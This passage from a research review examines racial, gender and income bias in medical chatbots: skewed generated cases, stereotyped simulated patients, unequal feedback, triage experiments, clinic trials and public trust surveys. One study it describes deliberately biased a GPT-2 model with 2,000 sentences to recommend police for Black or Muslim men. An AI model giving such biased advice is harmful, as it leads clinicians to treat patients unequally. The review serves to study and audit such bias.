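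The studies usually relied on expert reviewers, generally ten or fewer, who can easily miss a skewed mix of patients, especially in a small set of cases. In 29 of the studies, the model wrote ten cases or fewer. The evidence is also dated, since GPT-4 family models were by far the most commonly used and only two studies used a GPT-5 model.

In one reviewed study, Andrew and Montalbano had ChatGPT revise the mix of patients in its own cases. In March and May 2024, they asked the free version, running on GPT-3.5, for exam-style cases of five inherited conditions. They then asked how common each condition was outside the group usually associated with it, and finally requested new cases "given the above information". The table shows the percentage of patients who belonged to the expected group, with each percentage based on 20 cases.

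| Condition and expected group | First request | After the follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease, African American | 100% | 25% |
| Cystic fibrosis, White | 100% | 20% |
| Tay-Sachs disease, Ashkenazi Jewish | 100% | 15% |
| Beta-thalassaemia, Mediterranean | 100% | 0% |
| ALDH2 deficiency (trouble breaking down alcohol), East Asian | 100% | 90% |

The second set was more diverse but in some ways less accurate. The paper gives the rate of sickle cell disease as 1 in 350 African American newborns and 1 in 2,070 newborns overall. If about one in seven American newborns is Black, these rates imply that roughly 85% of newborns with the disease are Black. The share of Black patients was therefore about 15 percentage points too high in the first set and about 60 points too low in the second. The follow-up question had drawn attention to other groups, and the new patients mostly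 came from groups that ChatGPT had just listed.

Zack and colleagues also found that asking GPT-4 to consider how common a disease is in each group made little difference. Asking it to avoid bias made it overrepresent women and Black patients for every disease. A school that needs a particular mix of patients can avoid the problem by choosing each patient's age, sex and ethnicity itself and stating them in the prompt.

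### Stereotyped and missing patients

A set of cases can include the right number of patients from each ethnic group and still describe them in biased ways, which a count of patients would miss. *Almost Clinical* (2026) examined invented mental health records generated from prompts that specified the patient's ethnicity. A Llama model mentioned marijuana 25 times in stories about White British patients and 1,189 times in those about Afro-Caribbean patients. The Afro-Caribbean stories came in two versions, which may explain a doubling but not a 48-fold difference. A Mistral model given the same task mentioned it 26 and 77 times, respectively. Both models had generated statements acknowledging the need to address racial stereotypes.

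Simulated patients can also introduce stereotypes, because the model has to generate the way a person talks. *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* (Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which teachers set a patient's education, health literacy, cultural background, command of the language and personality. The software turns these settings into instructions, for instance that patients with low literacy should use everyday words and analogies and make occasional grammatical errors.

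Practising with such patients is useful, but a student who meets low health literacy and ungrammatical speech together in every session may start to judge patients' understanding by their grammar. Health literacy means being able to find, understand and use health information, and many people who struggle with it speak grammatically. Four physicians tried the tool with three models and generally thought that the patients' language was realistic. Their opinion is weak evidence that the patients aren't stereotypes, because a stereotype can seem realistic to someone who already believes it.

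Cultural settings carry a similar risk. Jia and Qi (2026), in *Digital Standardized Patients*, argue that simulated patients for Chinese students should follow local communication habits. They cite a survey of 1,000 patients in which those in China reported more restraint in expressing emotion than those in Britain. The difference may be real on average, but if every simulated Chinese patient is reserved, students won't learn to respond to one who isn't. Jia and Qi also warn of stereotyping by region, age and education, but give no data on how often it happens.

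Research outside medicine shows how models play such a role when given only a demographic label. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models stereotyped nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern characters in particular, and switched language only when playing Hispanic ones. Suggesting the character's background with a surname seemed to reduce the stereotyping. An identity-swap test could vary only a simulated patient's ethnicity. Grammatical errors, mentions of drugs or religion, and refusals of treatment should then be about equally common in every version.

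Simulated cases can leave out whole groups of patients. In *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models*, models wrote 40 plastic surgery consultations without instructions about gender. All 40 patients were women, and none were children or older adults. If only 10% of real patients were men, a random sample of 40 would include no men about 1.5% of the time. Zouakia and colleagues describe a similar gap in training scenarios about older people, which included few LGBTQIA+ or Indigenous patients and mostly took place in hospitals or doctors' offices. Students also need to practise with people whose housing or family circumstances make treatment harder.

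A simulated patient may also understand more than a real one would. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* compared how well four models imitated different groups of readers. The models were most reliable for groups whose members gave similar answers and least reliable for those whose answers varied, the groups that most need testing. The paper warns that models may reproduce the understanding of well-educated men who rarely need care. A student who practises an explanation on such a patient could wrongly conclude that the explanation was clear.

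### Feedback and grades

Some simulated-patient chatbots also score students after the conversation and suggest improvements, so a biased system could give students unequal teaching as well as unequal marks.

The most detailed evidence comes from feedback on schoolchildren's essays. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four older models, including GPT-4o, for comments to help revise 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14). They submitted each essay repeatedly, changing only the description of the student, and compared how often each word appeared in the comments.

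The same essays drew different comments depending on how the prompt described the student. When it described the student as an English language learner, the comments concentrated on spelling, verbs and vocabulary, with less on evidence and argument. Comments for students described as Hispanic also focused on correct English, although the prompt didn't mention their language skills. Students described as Black got more praise, with words such as "powerful", and less criticism. Comments for students described as White focused more on evidence and the structure of the argument. Students who are never told that an argument is weak have less chance to fix it.

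The researchers also measured how much of the feedback consisted of the 20 words most typical of each group. For Black students, the share rose from 1.0% without a description to 2.9% with one. Part of that rise was inevitable because the researchers picked the words from the same feedback in which they counted them. In a separate test with names such as Lakisha and Juan, which avoids this problem, the effects were smaller, less consistent and often noisy. This result matters for medical schools because their grading software is more likely to receive a student's name than a statement of race.

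Bias may affect scores as well as comments. The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 marked the same writing sample differently depending on the imaginary pupil's race, social class and type of school. In practice, a student's background is more likely to show in their writing style than to be stated. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a way to test for this in mathematics, programming and essays, by varying the style and measuring whether the score changes. A medical school could do the same with a patient note, keeping the findings and diagnosis fixed while rewriting the English as a non-native speaker might write it.

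Evidence on medical students is thin. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity* (Ndacyayisenga, Kidega and Can, 2026), a review of 27 studies, reports that software for detecting AI-written text wrongly flagged 50% to 61% of work by non-native English speakers, compared with under 5% for native speakers. It also reports that automated scoring rated non-native speakers 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations lower than native speakers. A drop of that size would move an average student to between the 31st and the 12th percentile.

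The detection and scoring experiments that the review lists used essays by native and non-native speakers and work by English language learners in general, so these figures shouldn't be quoted as findings about medical students. The review also gives two different counts of the experiments it includes, three and six. A lower score isn't necessarily a biased one. To show bias, researchers need to compare the software's marks with those of human examiners who graded the same work without knowing who wrote it.

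*How does AI-generated assessment compare to expert assessment in simulation-based experiences* came close to making that comparison. In the study, 60 medical students interviewed simulated patients, and the researchers compared AI and human scores for 30 of the conversations. Agreement was good or very good on ten of eleven items. But only two of the students were Black and five were Hispanic, so the study couldn't show whether the software agreed with human examiners equally well for every group. A school could learn more by re-scoring unchanged transcripts to measure how much the scores vary, then re-scoring the same transcripts under different names.

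### What students absorb

None of these studies measured whether students pick up stereotypes from chatbots. The counts show that models write skewed sets of cases, and the earlier research on pain shows that some trainees hold false beliefs about race, but no experiment connects the two findings. Docking and colleagues list effects on clinical decisions as a question for future research.

Few studies measure learning at all. In *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients*, Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2025) found 23 studies that tried out simulated patients, but only five measured learning objectively. Most of the 23 asked whether users liked the experience. Zouakia and colleagues likewise found that few studies of generated cases measured students' performance.

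*AI-generated Feedback Following Social Robotic Virtual Patient Interactions and Medical Student Performance* compared students who received AI feedback after practice sessions with students who didn't. The students who received feedback later scored higher in a practical exam, particularly on taking a medical history. The study didn't assign students at random, but it suggests that a chatbot's feedback can affect how students perform in an exam. It doesn't show whether a skewed mix of patients would also affect them.

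An experiment could answer this question by randomly giving students either a skewed or a balanced set of cases on the same diseases. Some weeks later, they would diagnose new patients, including a White man with sarcoidosis and a Black child with cystic fibrosis. If 75% of the balanced group and 60% of the skewed group recognised a disease in an untypical patient, a test with one question per student would need about 150 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With several questions per student, fewer students would be needed. Afterwards, the skewed group would need to see the patients missing from their cases, so that the experiment didn't leave them with a false link between race and disease.

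## Finding out whether biased advice leads to harm

Biased advice harms a patient only if people in the affected group use the chatbot, it gives them worse answers, someone acts on a worse answer, and the patient's health suffers as a result. Most studies of bias test only whether the answers differ.

### From a different answer to an injury

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the steps combine. Suppose 10,000 people from one group ask a chatbot about new symptoms, and 4% of them (400 people) have an emergency. The chatbot under-triages their emergencies 5 percentage points more often than those of another group, so 20 more people get advice that isn't urgent enough. If half of them follow it, 10 more people wrongly stay away from care:

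10,000 × 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 10

Not all ten would be injured, since some would recover anyway and others would go to hospital when they felt worse. If one in five suffered lasting damage, the bias would injure two people.

If injuries from chatbot advice happened to 8 in 10,000 users in the group affected by bias and 6 in 10,000 in the other group, researchers would need about 275,000 users from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An ordinary study would almost certainly miss it. But so many people ask chatbots health questions that a risk too small to show up in a trial could still injure many of them.

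There is less evidence for each later step between using a chatbot and being harmed by its advice. Surveys show that groups whom medicine has served badly do use health chatbots, and tests show that some models give them worse answers. In *EQUITRIAGE*, for example, when swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-V3.1's triage rating, the change disadvantaged women about twice as often as men. Evidence that people act on a chatbot's answers comes mostly from experiments with invented patients. Hardly any studies have followed real patients and compared their health by group.

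### What the public does with a chatbot's advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reported a randomised experiment with 1,298 British adults. Each played the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

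Participants got help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or, in the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Model alone: right level of care | Model alone: relevant condition | Model talking to a participant: relevant condition |
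|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The participants' own final answers were much worse. With each of the three models, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

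Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms, and the participant added more later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants weren't very good at picking out the correct ones.

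Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, sent GPT-4o very similar messages. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, attributes the difference to one participant's phrase "the worst headache I've ever had". According to the paper, both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the one told to seek emergency care mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. That detail is medically important, although the other symptoms were alarming even without it. Each message got only one answer, so chance could also explain the difference.

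The main article reports no results by race, income or sex, though its supplement breaks them down by sex. That breakdown compares the people using the chatbot, some of whom were playing a patient of the other sex, so it can't replace an identity-swap test.

The experiment is still relevant to bias because it shows how a chatbot could serve groups unequally even if it always gave equal answers to equal messages. GPT-4o was 29 percentage points less likely to name a relevant condition in conversation than when it read the full case. If that drop were 25 points for one group of patients and 35 for another, the 10-point difference would be larger than most differences identity-swap tests have found in urgency ratings.

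Simulated participants didn't reproduce these problems. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores on particular scenarios hardly predicted how real people would do. An evaluator therefore has to recruit people from the groups in question and observe what they type and decide.

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and OpenAI told Riddle that it has since corrected some of the problems. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions. The participants also weren't ill, and someone who is frightened or in pain may describe symptoms differently and be either more or less willing to follow advice.

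### Whether clinicians pass biased advice on

A clinician who reads a chatbot's advice before it reaches the patient may catch a biased recommendation. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was Black or White and whether the summary indicated that he was Muslim. Participants then chose whether to send medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if they thought he might become violent.

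Some participants got no AI advice. Others saw advice from a version of GPT-2 that the researchers had deliberately biased to suggest calling the police much more often for Black or Muslim men. They used only 2,000 example sentences to bias it. The advice was either a recommendation to call the police or a flag for a risk of violence. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that participants were more likely to choose calling the police when the man was Black or Muslim.

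| | No AI advice | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: Black compared with White | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Others: Black compared with White | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Others: Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four results for biased recommendations were statistically significant. If clinicians called the police for 30% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean that they called the police for about 40% of Black men. The biased recommendations affected clinicians about as much as everyone else, despite their clinical experience.

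Adam and colleagues conclude that flags allowed people to keep their original, unbiased judgement. The evidence for this is uneven. Judging by the published confidence intervals, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as that between clinicians' odds ratios of 1.54 and 1.12 about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for religion. Clinicians also clearly tended to follow the biased model's recommendations but not its flags. They may have distrusted the flags because this model suggested the police so often. If so, they might not distrust a model with a milder bias.

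Explaining the AI's reasoning hasn't proved a reliable safeguard against biased advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomised survey of hospital clinicians in 13 US states in 2022 and 2023, according to The Hospitalist. The AI models they tested weren't chatbots. Advice from a systematically biased model made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and explanations didn't significantly help, Healthcare Dive reports.

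*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested advice from an actual chatbot. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. The actor was either a White man or a Black woman, and both used the same script. The physicians answered four questions about the case and could revise each answer after getting advice from GPT-4. The average score rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the White man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman.

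The physicians never received biased advice, because the researchers had checked that GPT-4's suggestions didn't depend on the patient's race or sex. This limits their conclusion that the AI improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias. Equal advice improved decisions for both patients, but with only 25 physicians per patient, the trial can't rule out a sizeable difference in how much it helped. The original gap between the patients barely changed, from 16 points to 15.

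That gap favoured the Black woman, whereas an earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them. They also found that by May 2024, the same prompts sometimes led ChatGPT to suggest a stress test within two or three days instead of a visit to the emergency department. A finding that a chatbot's advice is safe and equal may therefore not hold after an update.

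More recent trials show that physicians can be misled even when trained to use AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed invented patients. Those who received correct advice scored 84.9%, and those whose advice contained deliberate errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

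A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1 and planted errors in three of six cases to test whether reminders make physicians check the advice more carefully. Both trials planted general medical errors, not biased ones. Researchers could adapt the design by planting errors only in cases about, say, homeless patients, to test whether physicians catch these errors as often as they catch other errors.

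### Results from clinics

Trials in working clinics can measure how AI advice affects patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a 2025 trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. The staff were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often do the work of doctors. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check their notes for mistakes.

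Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of those in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool.

The researchers found no evidence that the tool's effect varied with the patient's sex or age. This is only mildly reassuring, because just 196 of the 9,347 patients analysed had a treatment failure. Assuming these failures were split between men and women in the same proportion as the patients, the trial could reliably detect a difference only if the tool's odds ratio for failure was about twice as high for one sex as for the other. Only 136 patients were over 55, and the subgroup analysis didn't cover income or ethnicity.

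An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and found that clinicians who used the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The later trial didn't find a clear reduction in treatment failures, perhaps because most patients at primary care clinics recover even after a mistake. Bias might likewise lead to more errors for one group without a visible difference in its health.

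In 1,000 cases from the trial where the tool had raised its most serious alert, the officers followed its advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. If officers dismissed alerts more often for some patients than for others, even an unbiased tool would lead to unequal care. Clinics that use such tools could check for this by comparing how often staff follow alerts for different groups of patients.

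Google's clinic study was much smaller. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 models, at a Boston clinic in 2025. Patients described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched live. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients analysed (90%), and the supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation.

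The patients were 49% White, 26% Black, 8% Hispanic and 5% Asian, and 68% were women. The main article gives no accuracy figures by race or sex. A breakdown by race would have been of limited use, because a comparison of about 48 White and 25 Black patients could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more.

The entry rules are a bigger limitation. The study accepted only patients whose primary language was English and who had an account on the clinic's website and a laptop or desktop computer. It excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health, and clinic staff had already filtered out emergencies. The study therefore left out many of the people most likely to receive unequal advice, and it couldn't measure under-triage of emergencies.

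### Why an injury caused by bias would be hard to recognise

There appears to be no documented case of a patient injured because a chatbot gave worse advice to people of their race, sex or class. This is weak evidence of safety, because a patient who stays at home after bad advice has no way of knowing what the chatbot would have told someone else.

Proving that a chatbot is biased wouldn't show which people got bad advice because of the bias. In the invented example, suppose the chatbot under-triages 20% of emergencies in the affected group and 15% in the other. Of the 400 people in the affected group with an emergency, 80 get bad advice, but 60 of them would have got it without the bias. Bias is responsible for the other 20 errors, which can't be told apart from the rest.

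An investigator could learn more by re-running the patient's messages several hundred times with different patient identities. If the chatbot gave the dangerous advice in 90% of runs for a Black patient and 10% for a White one, bias would be the likely cause. This only works if the patient kept the conversation and the company still has the same version of the model.

### Comparing the chatbot with the alternative

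A biased chatbot could still reduce inequality if the clinicians it assists or replaces are more biased. Beyond pain treatment, researchers have found gender bias in emergency triage across a range of complaints, according to *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025). The review *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes a study of 808 women who were eligible for statins, drugs that help prevent heart attacks. Black women had about half the odds of reporting that they took one (odds ratio 0.53), though cost and patients' choices may explain part of this gap.

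Direct comparisons between chatbots and clinicians are rare. In 2023, *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* compared ChatGPT-4 and Bard with clinicians who had answered the same 19 vignettes in earlier studies. Both the chatbots' and the clinicians' answers varied with the patient's race, gender or income. In one case, a chatbot suggested coronary artery disease for White women but not for Black or Hispanic women. The researchers kept only each chatbot's first answer to each version of a vignette, so some of the variation in the chatbots' answers may be noise, and the study doesn't establish whether the chatbots or the clinicians were more biased.

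A fairer comparison would give clinicians an identity-swap test too, but a nurse who sees the same case twice will probably notice. The 2025 paper on emergency triage avoids this problem by training a model to imitate nurses' past decisions, changing the patient's gender in the records, and checking whether the predicted decision changes. The result depends on how well the model imitates the nurses, because it may add biases of its own and doesn't have all the information they had.

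For some people, the alternative to a chatbot is no advice. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that AI advice is "substantially better than nothing". Even a biased chatbot can then help the group it serves less well. Suppose two groups each have 400 people with an emergency, and 160 in each group would stay at home without advice. With a biased chatbot, 100 stay at home in one group and 120 in the other. The chatbot has created a gap of 20 people, but withdrawing it would leave both groups worse off.

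According to Michigan Public (2026), a Kenyan clinician named Njeri said she would have sent a seriously ill child home if AI Consult hadn't checked her work. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. One success doesn't show that the tool improves care on average, but sub-Saharan Africa has only about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, and many patients there have no doctor to give a second opinion.

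In the British experiment, people with a chatbot did no better than people with a search engine, so it isn't safe to assume that any advice must help. Whether a chatbot helps may depend on what else a person can use, which differs between groups. A hospital that offers a chatbot at night should compare it with what its patients have at that hour, which may be a nurse's phone line for some and nothing for others.

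## Measuring trust in health chatbots across patient groups

A chatbot's advice matters only to people who trust it, meaning they are willing to rely on it. A chatbot deserves as much trust as its accuracy justifies, given what the person would do without it. If it is less accurate for one group of patients, it deserves less trust from them.

### Two ways to misplace trust

People can rely on a chatbot that gives their group bad advice, or avoid one that would help them. In an invented example, people deciding whether to see a doctor are right 75% of the time on their own. A chatbot is right 90% of the time for men and 65% for women, and 60% of each sex follow its advice.

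Suppose 600 of 1,000 women follow a chatbot's advice, and this makes each of them 10 percentage points less likely to decide correctly, causing 60 extra mistakes. Suppose also that 400 of 1,000 men ignore the chatbot when following it would have made each of them 15 points more likely to decide correctly, which also causes 60 extra mistakes. A survey would find that men and women trust the chatbot equally, since 600 in each group follow it, but would miss both problems.

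Trust should also depend on the particular answer. If people follow 80% of a chatbot's correct answers and 75% of its wrong ones, they are barely distinguishing between them. An evaluator needs both rates for each patient group. Opinion surveys can show which groups use chatbots and believe them, but they don't measure either rate.

### Why surveys give such different figures

Three large US surveys asked people who use AI for health how far they believe it.

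| Survey | Users asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, October 2025 | Anyone who ever gets health information from chatbots | 18% call it extremely or very accurate, 58% somewhat, 23% not too or not at all |
| Gallup, October–December 2025 | Used AI for health in the past 30 days | 33% trust its accuracy, 33% neither trust nor distrust it, 34% distrust it |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | Used AI for physical health in the past year | 69% trust it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to give reliable health information |

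The Pew Research Center figures come from a survey of 5,111 adults, reported in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (2026). The polling company Gallup and its partner West Health surveyed 5,630 adults. According to their *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information*, they asked how much people "trust or distrust the accuracy" of health information and advice from AI. KFF interviewed 1,343 adults, of whom 407 had used AI for physical health.

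Most of the disagreement probably comes from the answer options. Gallup offered a neutral option, which a third of users chose. Pew's 18% leaves out everyone who answered "somewhat accurate", and including them would raise it to 76%. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports that only 4% of recent users in Gallup's survey strongly trusted the information.

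People can also find a chatbot useful without fully believing it. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 1,306 users "how helpful is the health and medical information you get" from chatbots. Nearly half called it extremely or very helpful, and almost all the rest called it somewhat helpful.

### Differences between groups

The October 2025 Pew survey gives the most detailed breakdown of users' views on accuracy.

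| Users of chatbots for health | Extremely or very accurate | Not too or not at all accurate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 16% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 17% | 26% |
| Men | 17% | 21% |
| Women | 19% | 24% |
| Ages 18–29 | 21% | 18% |
| Ages 50 and over | 17% | 27% |
| Upper income | 19% | 17% |
| Lower income | 20% | 26% |

The differences in the first column are too small to mean much. In the second column, older and poorer users appear somewhat more sceptical. Use varies far more than belief does. Among adults under 30, 32% get health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with 10% of those 65 and over.

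The table doesn't show how far Black and Asian users believe chatbots, because Pew Research Center had too few of them to report separately. This is a serious gap because both groups are among the most likely to get health information from chatbots. About 29% of Black adults and 40% of Asian adults do so at least sometimes, compared with about 17% of White adults.

KFF's survey, which had 407 users in total, was also too small to compare trust between racial groups reliably. If 69% of White users and 59% of Black users trusted AI, a survey would need about 360 users of each race to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

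Evidence on language is even weaker. KFF conducted 75 interviews in Spanish, and if three in ten of those people had used AI for health, only about 22 were users. Pew also interviews in Spanish, but its Asian respondents are mainly English speakers. These surveys provide very little evidence about trust among people who use chatbots in other languages, who may get the least accurate answers.

Surveying only users can also overstate trust, because people who distrust chatbots tend not to use them. KFF found that only 18% of people who hadn't used AI for physical health trusted it for health information, compared with 69% of users. If 60 of a group's 100 users trust a chatbot, and bad answers drive away 30 of the other 40, trust among the remaining users rises from 60% to 86%. The chatbot could then appear to be gaining the group's trust even though it is failing them.

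In its June 2026 survey, Pew asked all 3,488 adults whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress. For loneliness, 39% said chatbots hurt more and 19% said they help more. Kikuchi and colleagues report that Asian adults leaned the other way, with 25% saying they hurt more and 37% saying they help more. High use by a group is poor evidence of high trust. Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older people do, yet 49% of them thought chatbots did lonely people more harm than good.

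### How past discrimination may affect trust

Past discrimination could either lower or raise a patient's trust in health chatbots. A patient whose doctor dismissed her pain may distrust anything connected with medicine, or she may turn to a chatbot to avoid being dismissed again.

Among the recent users Gallup surveyed, 21% said they had used AI because a healthcare provider had made them feel dismissed or ignored. Raynes and Maese don't report how this share varied by race or sex, so it isn't clear whether the groups that medicine has treated worst gave this reason more often.

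KFF found that 21% of Black and 19% of Hispanic adults had used AI for mental health advice in the past year, compared with 12% of White adults. Use of AI for physical health advice didn't differ by race. Mistreatment might explain the difference in mental health use, but so might cost. Among uninsured people, 30% used AI for mental health, compared with 14% of insured people. KFF notes that race, age and insurance are interrelated.

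In the October 2025 Pew survey, 74% of upper-income adults who got health information from doctors and other providers called it highly accurate, compared with 58% of lower-income adults. For chatbots, the figures were 19% and 20%. The gap between providers and chatbots was smaller among lower-income adults because they rated providers lower and chatbots about the same. The comparison is imperfect because fewer people rated chatbots than providers.

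In an older Pew survey reported by IT-Online, Americans who saw racial bias in medicine as a problem tended to think that AI could help. However, respondents were judging what AI might do, and may have had little experience with actual chatbots.

None of these results connects a person's own experience of discrimination with their trust in chatbots. A survey could do so by asking the same people about both and comparing those of similar race, age, income and insurance status.

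### Whether people can tell good answers from bad

In a May 2026 KFF survey of 2,480 adults, 56% were very or somewhat confident that they could tell whether health information from AI tools was true or false, but only 14% were very confident. Among people who used AI for health at least monthly, 69% were very or somewhat confident, compared with 51% of everyone else.

Adults may have become more confident that they can tell true from false chatbot information. KFF found that 56% were not confident in 2024, compared with 44% in 2026, but the 2024 question covered information in general and the 2026 question covered only health information.

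Confidence is also a poor measure of ability. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that people consistently overestimate their skills on the standard questionnaire about finding and judging online health information. That questionnaire dates from 2006, and the review found no validated test of how well people judge AI's medical answers. So KFF's finding that younger, richer and better-educated adults are more confident doesn't show that they are better protected.

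Results are less favorable in tests of actual performance. In the British experiment by Bean and colleagues, participants often failed to benefit from a chatbot's correct suggestion, which can be as harmful as believing a wrong one.

Fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. DeVerna and colleagues describe how one of them left an emergency room with gallstones and searched for a suitable diet. Google's AI summary recommended a diet and cited an article from the Mayo Clinic, a well-known US hospital group, but the article called that diet ineffective and risky. Checking the source exposed the error, but a reader who trusted the Mayo Clinic's name would have had no reason to check.

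A warm tone may have a similar effect. DeVerna and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots' replies were rated more empathetic than doctors', though the chatbots' replies were longer and some of the raters were clinicians. If a chatbot is equally fluent and warm in English and Spanish but less accurate in Spanish, Spanish speakers can't tell from its style that its answers are less accurate.

A direct test would show people from each group some correct answers and some with a planted error, then record which answers they would follow. Some errors should concern the group itself, such as a false claim about kidney function in Black patients. The answers should be equally long and polished, so that participants can't identify the errors by style.

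### Telling patients that AI was involved

In the June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans thought it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them when AI is part of their care. Among a random half of the sample (1,737 people), 81% wanted to be told if AI was used to make a diagnosis, compared with 56% if it was used to schedule an appointment.

Many patients apparently aren't told when a provider uses AI in their care, or don't remember. When asked whether a provider had ever done so, 46% of adults weren't sure. Of the 607 who said yes, 22% understood extremely or very well how it had been used.

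In a Pew Research Center survey, 86% of White adults wanted to be told if AI was used in their diagnosis, compared with 83% of Asian, 72% of Hispanic and 64% of Black adults. This is the opposite of what one might expect given some groups' history of mistreatment. Black adults were also more likely than White adults to be unsure (15% against 7%). They may worry less about AI, or they may doubt that being told would change anything. The second explanation fits poorly with the survey's finding that 60% of White adults felt they had little or no say over AI in their care, compared with 43% of Black adults.

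Disclosure could damage trust in the clinician as well as in the message. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls*, 47% of adults expected AI to worsen patient-doctor relationships, and only 10% expected it to improve them. These predictions are about healthcare in general, and a patient might react differently to a clear message from a doctor she knows.

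Researchers would need an experiment to measure how telling patients about AI use affects their trust. They would give patients the same message, tell a random half that AI drafted it and a doctor checked it, and then ask everyone how much they trust the message and the doctor. About 700 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in trust from 70% to 60%. Detecting a fall ten points larger for Black patients than for White patients would take about 2,800, because researchers would have to estimate the effect in each group and compare the two.

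### Whether bias lowers trust

Biased chatbots could plausibly lose the trust of the groups they serve badly, but this is still an assumption. The surveys by Pew, KFF and Gallup described here don't report whether people think chatbots treat their own group unfairly, or whether those who think so trust chatbots less.

Bias may not lower trust by itself, because users see only their own answers. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong advice 20% of the time to one group and 15% of the time to another. Over ten questions, a person in the worse-served group would get an average of 2 wrong answers instead of 1.5, and would probably not notice the difference. Raynes and Maese report that 11% of recent users thought AI had recommended something unsafe, so people do notice some bad advice. But a person can recognise an unsafe answer without knowing that it was related to race or sex.

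If people usually can't see the bias that affects them, they may trust the chatbot too much. News coverage could change this, but it could also make them trust chatbots too little. A headline about racist chatbots, based on models from 2023, might lead Black patients to avoid a newer system that serves them well.

Researchers could test this by extending the disclosure experiment. They would give some participants the results of a real audit, including the task, the model and the size of any gap, and tell others only that AI is biased. Participants would then judge both correct and incorrect answers. Useful information should lead the affected group to reject more incorrect answers without rejecting more correct ones.

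### Clinicians and students

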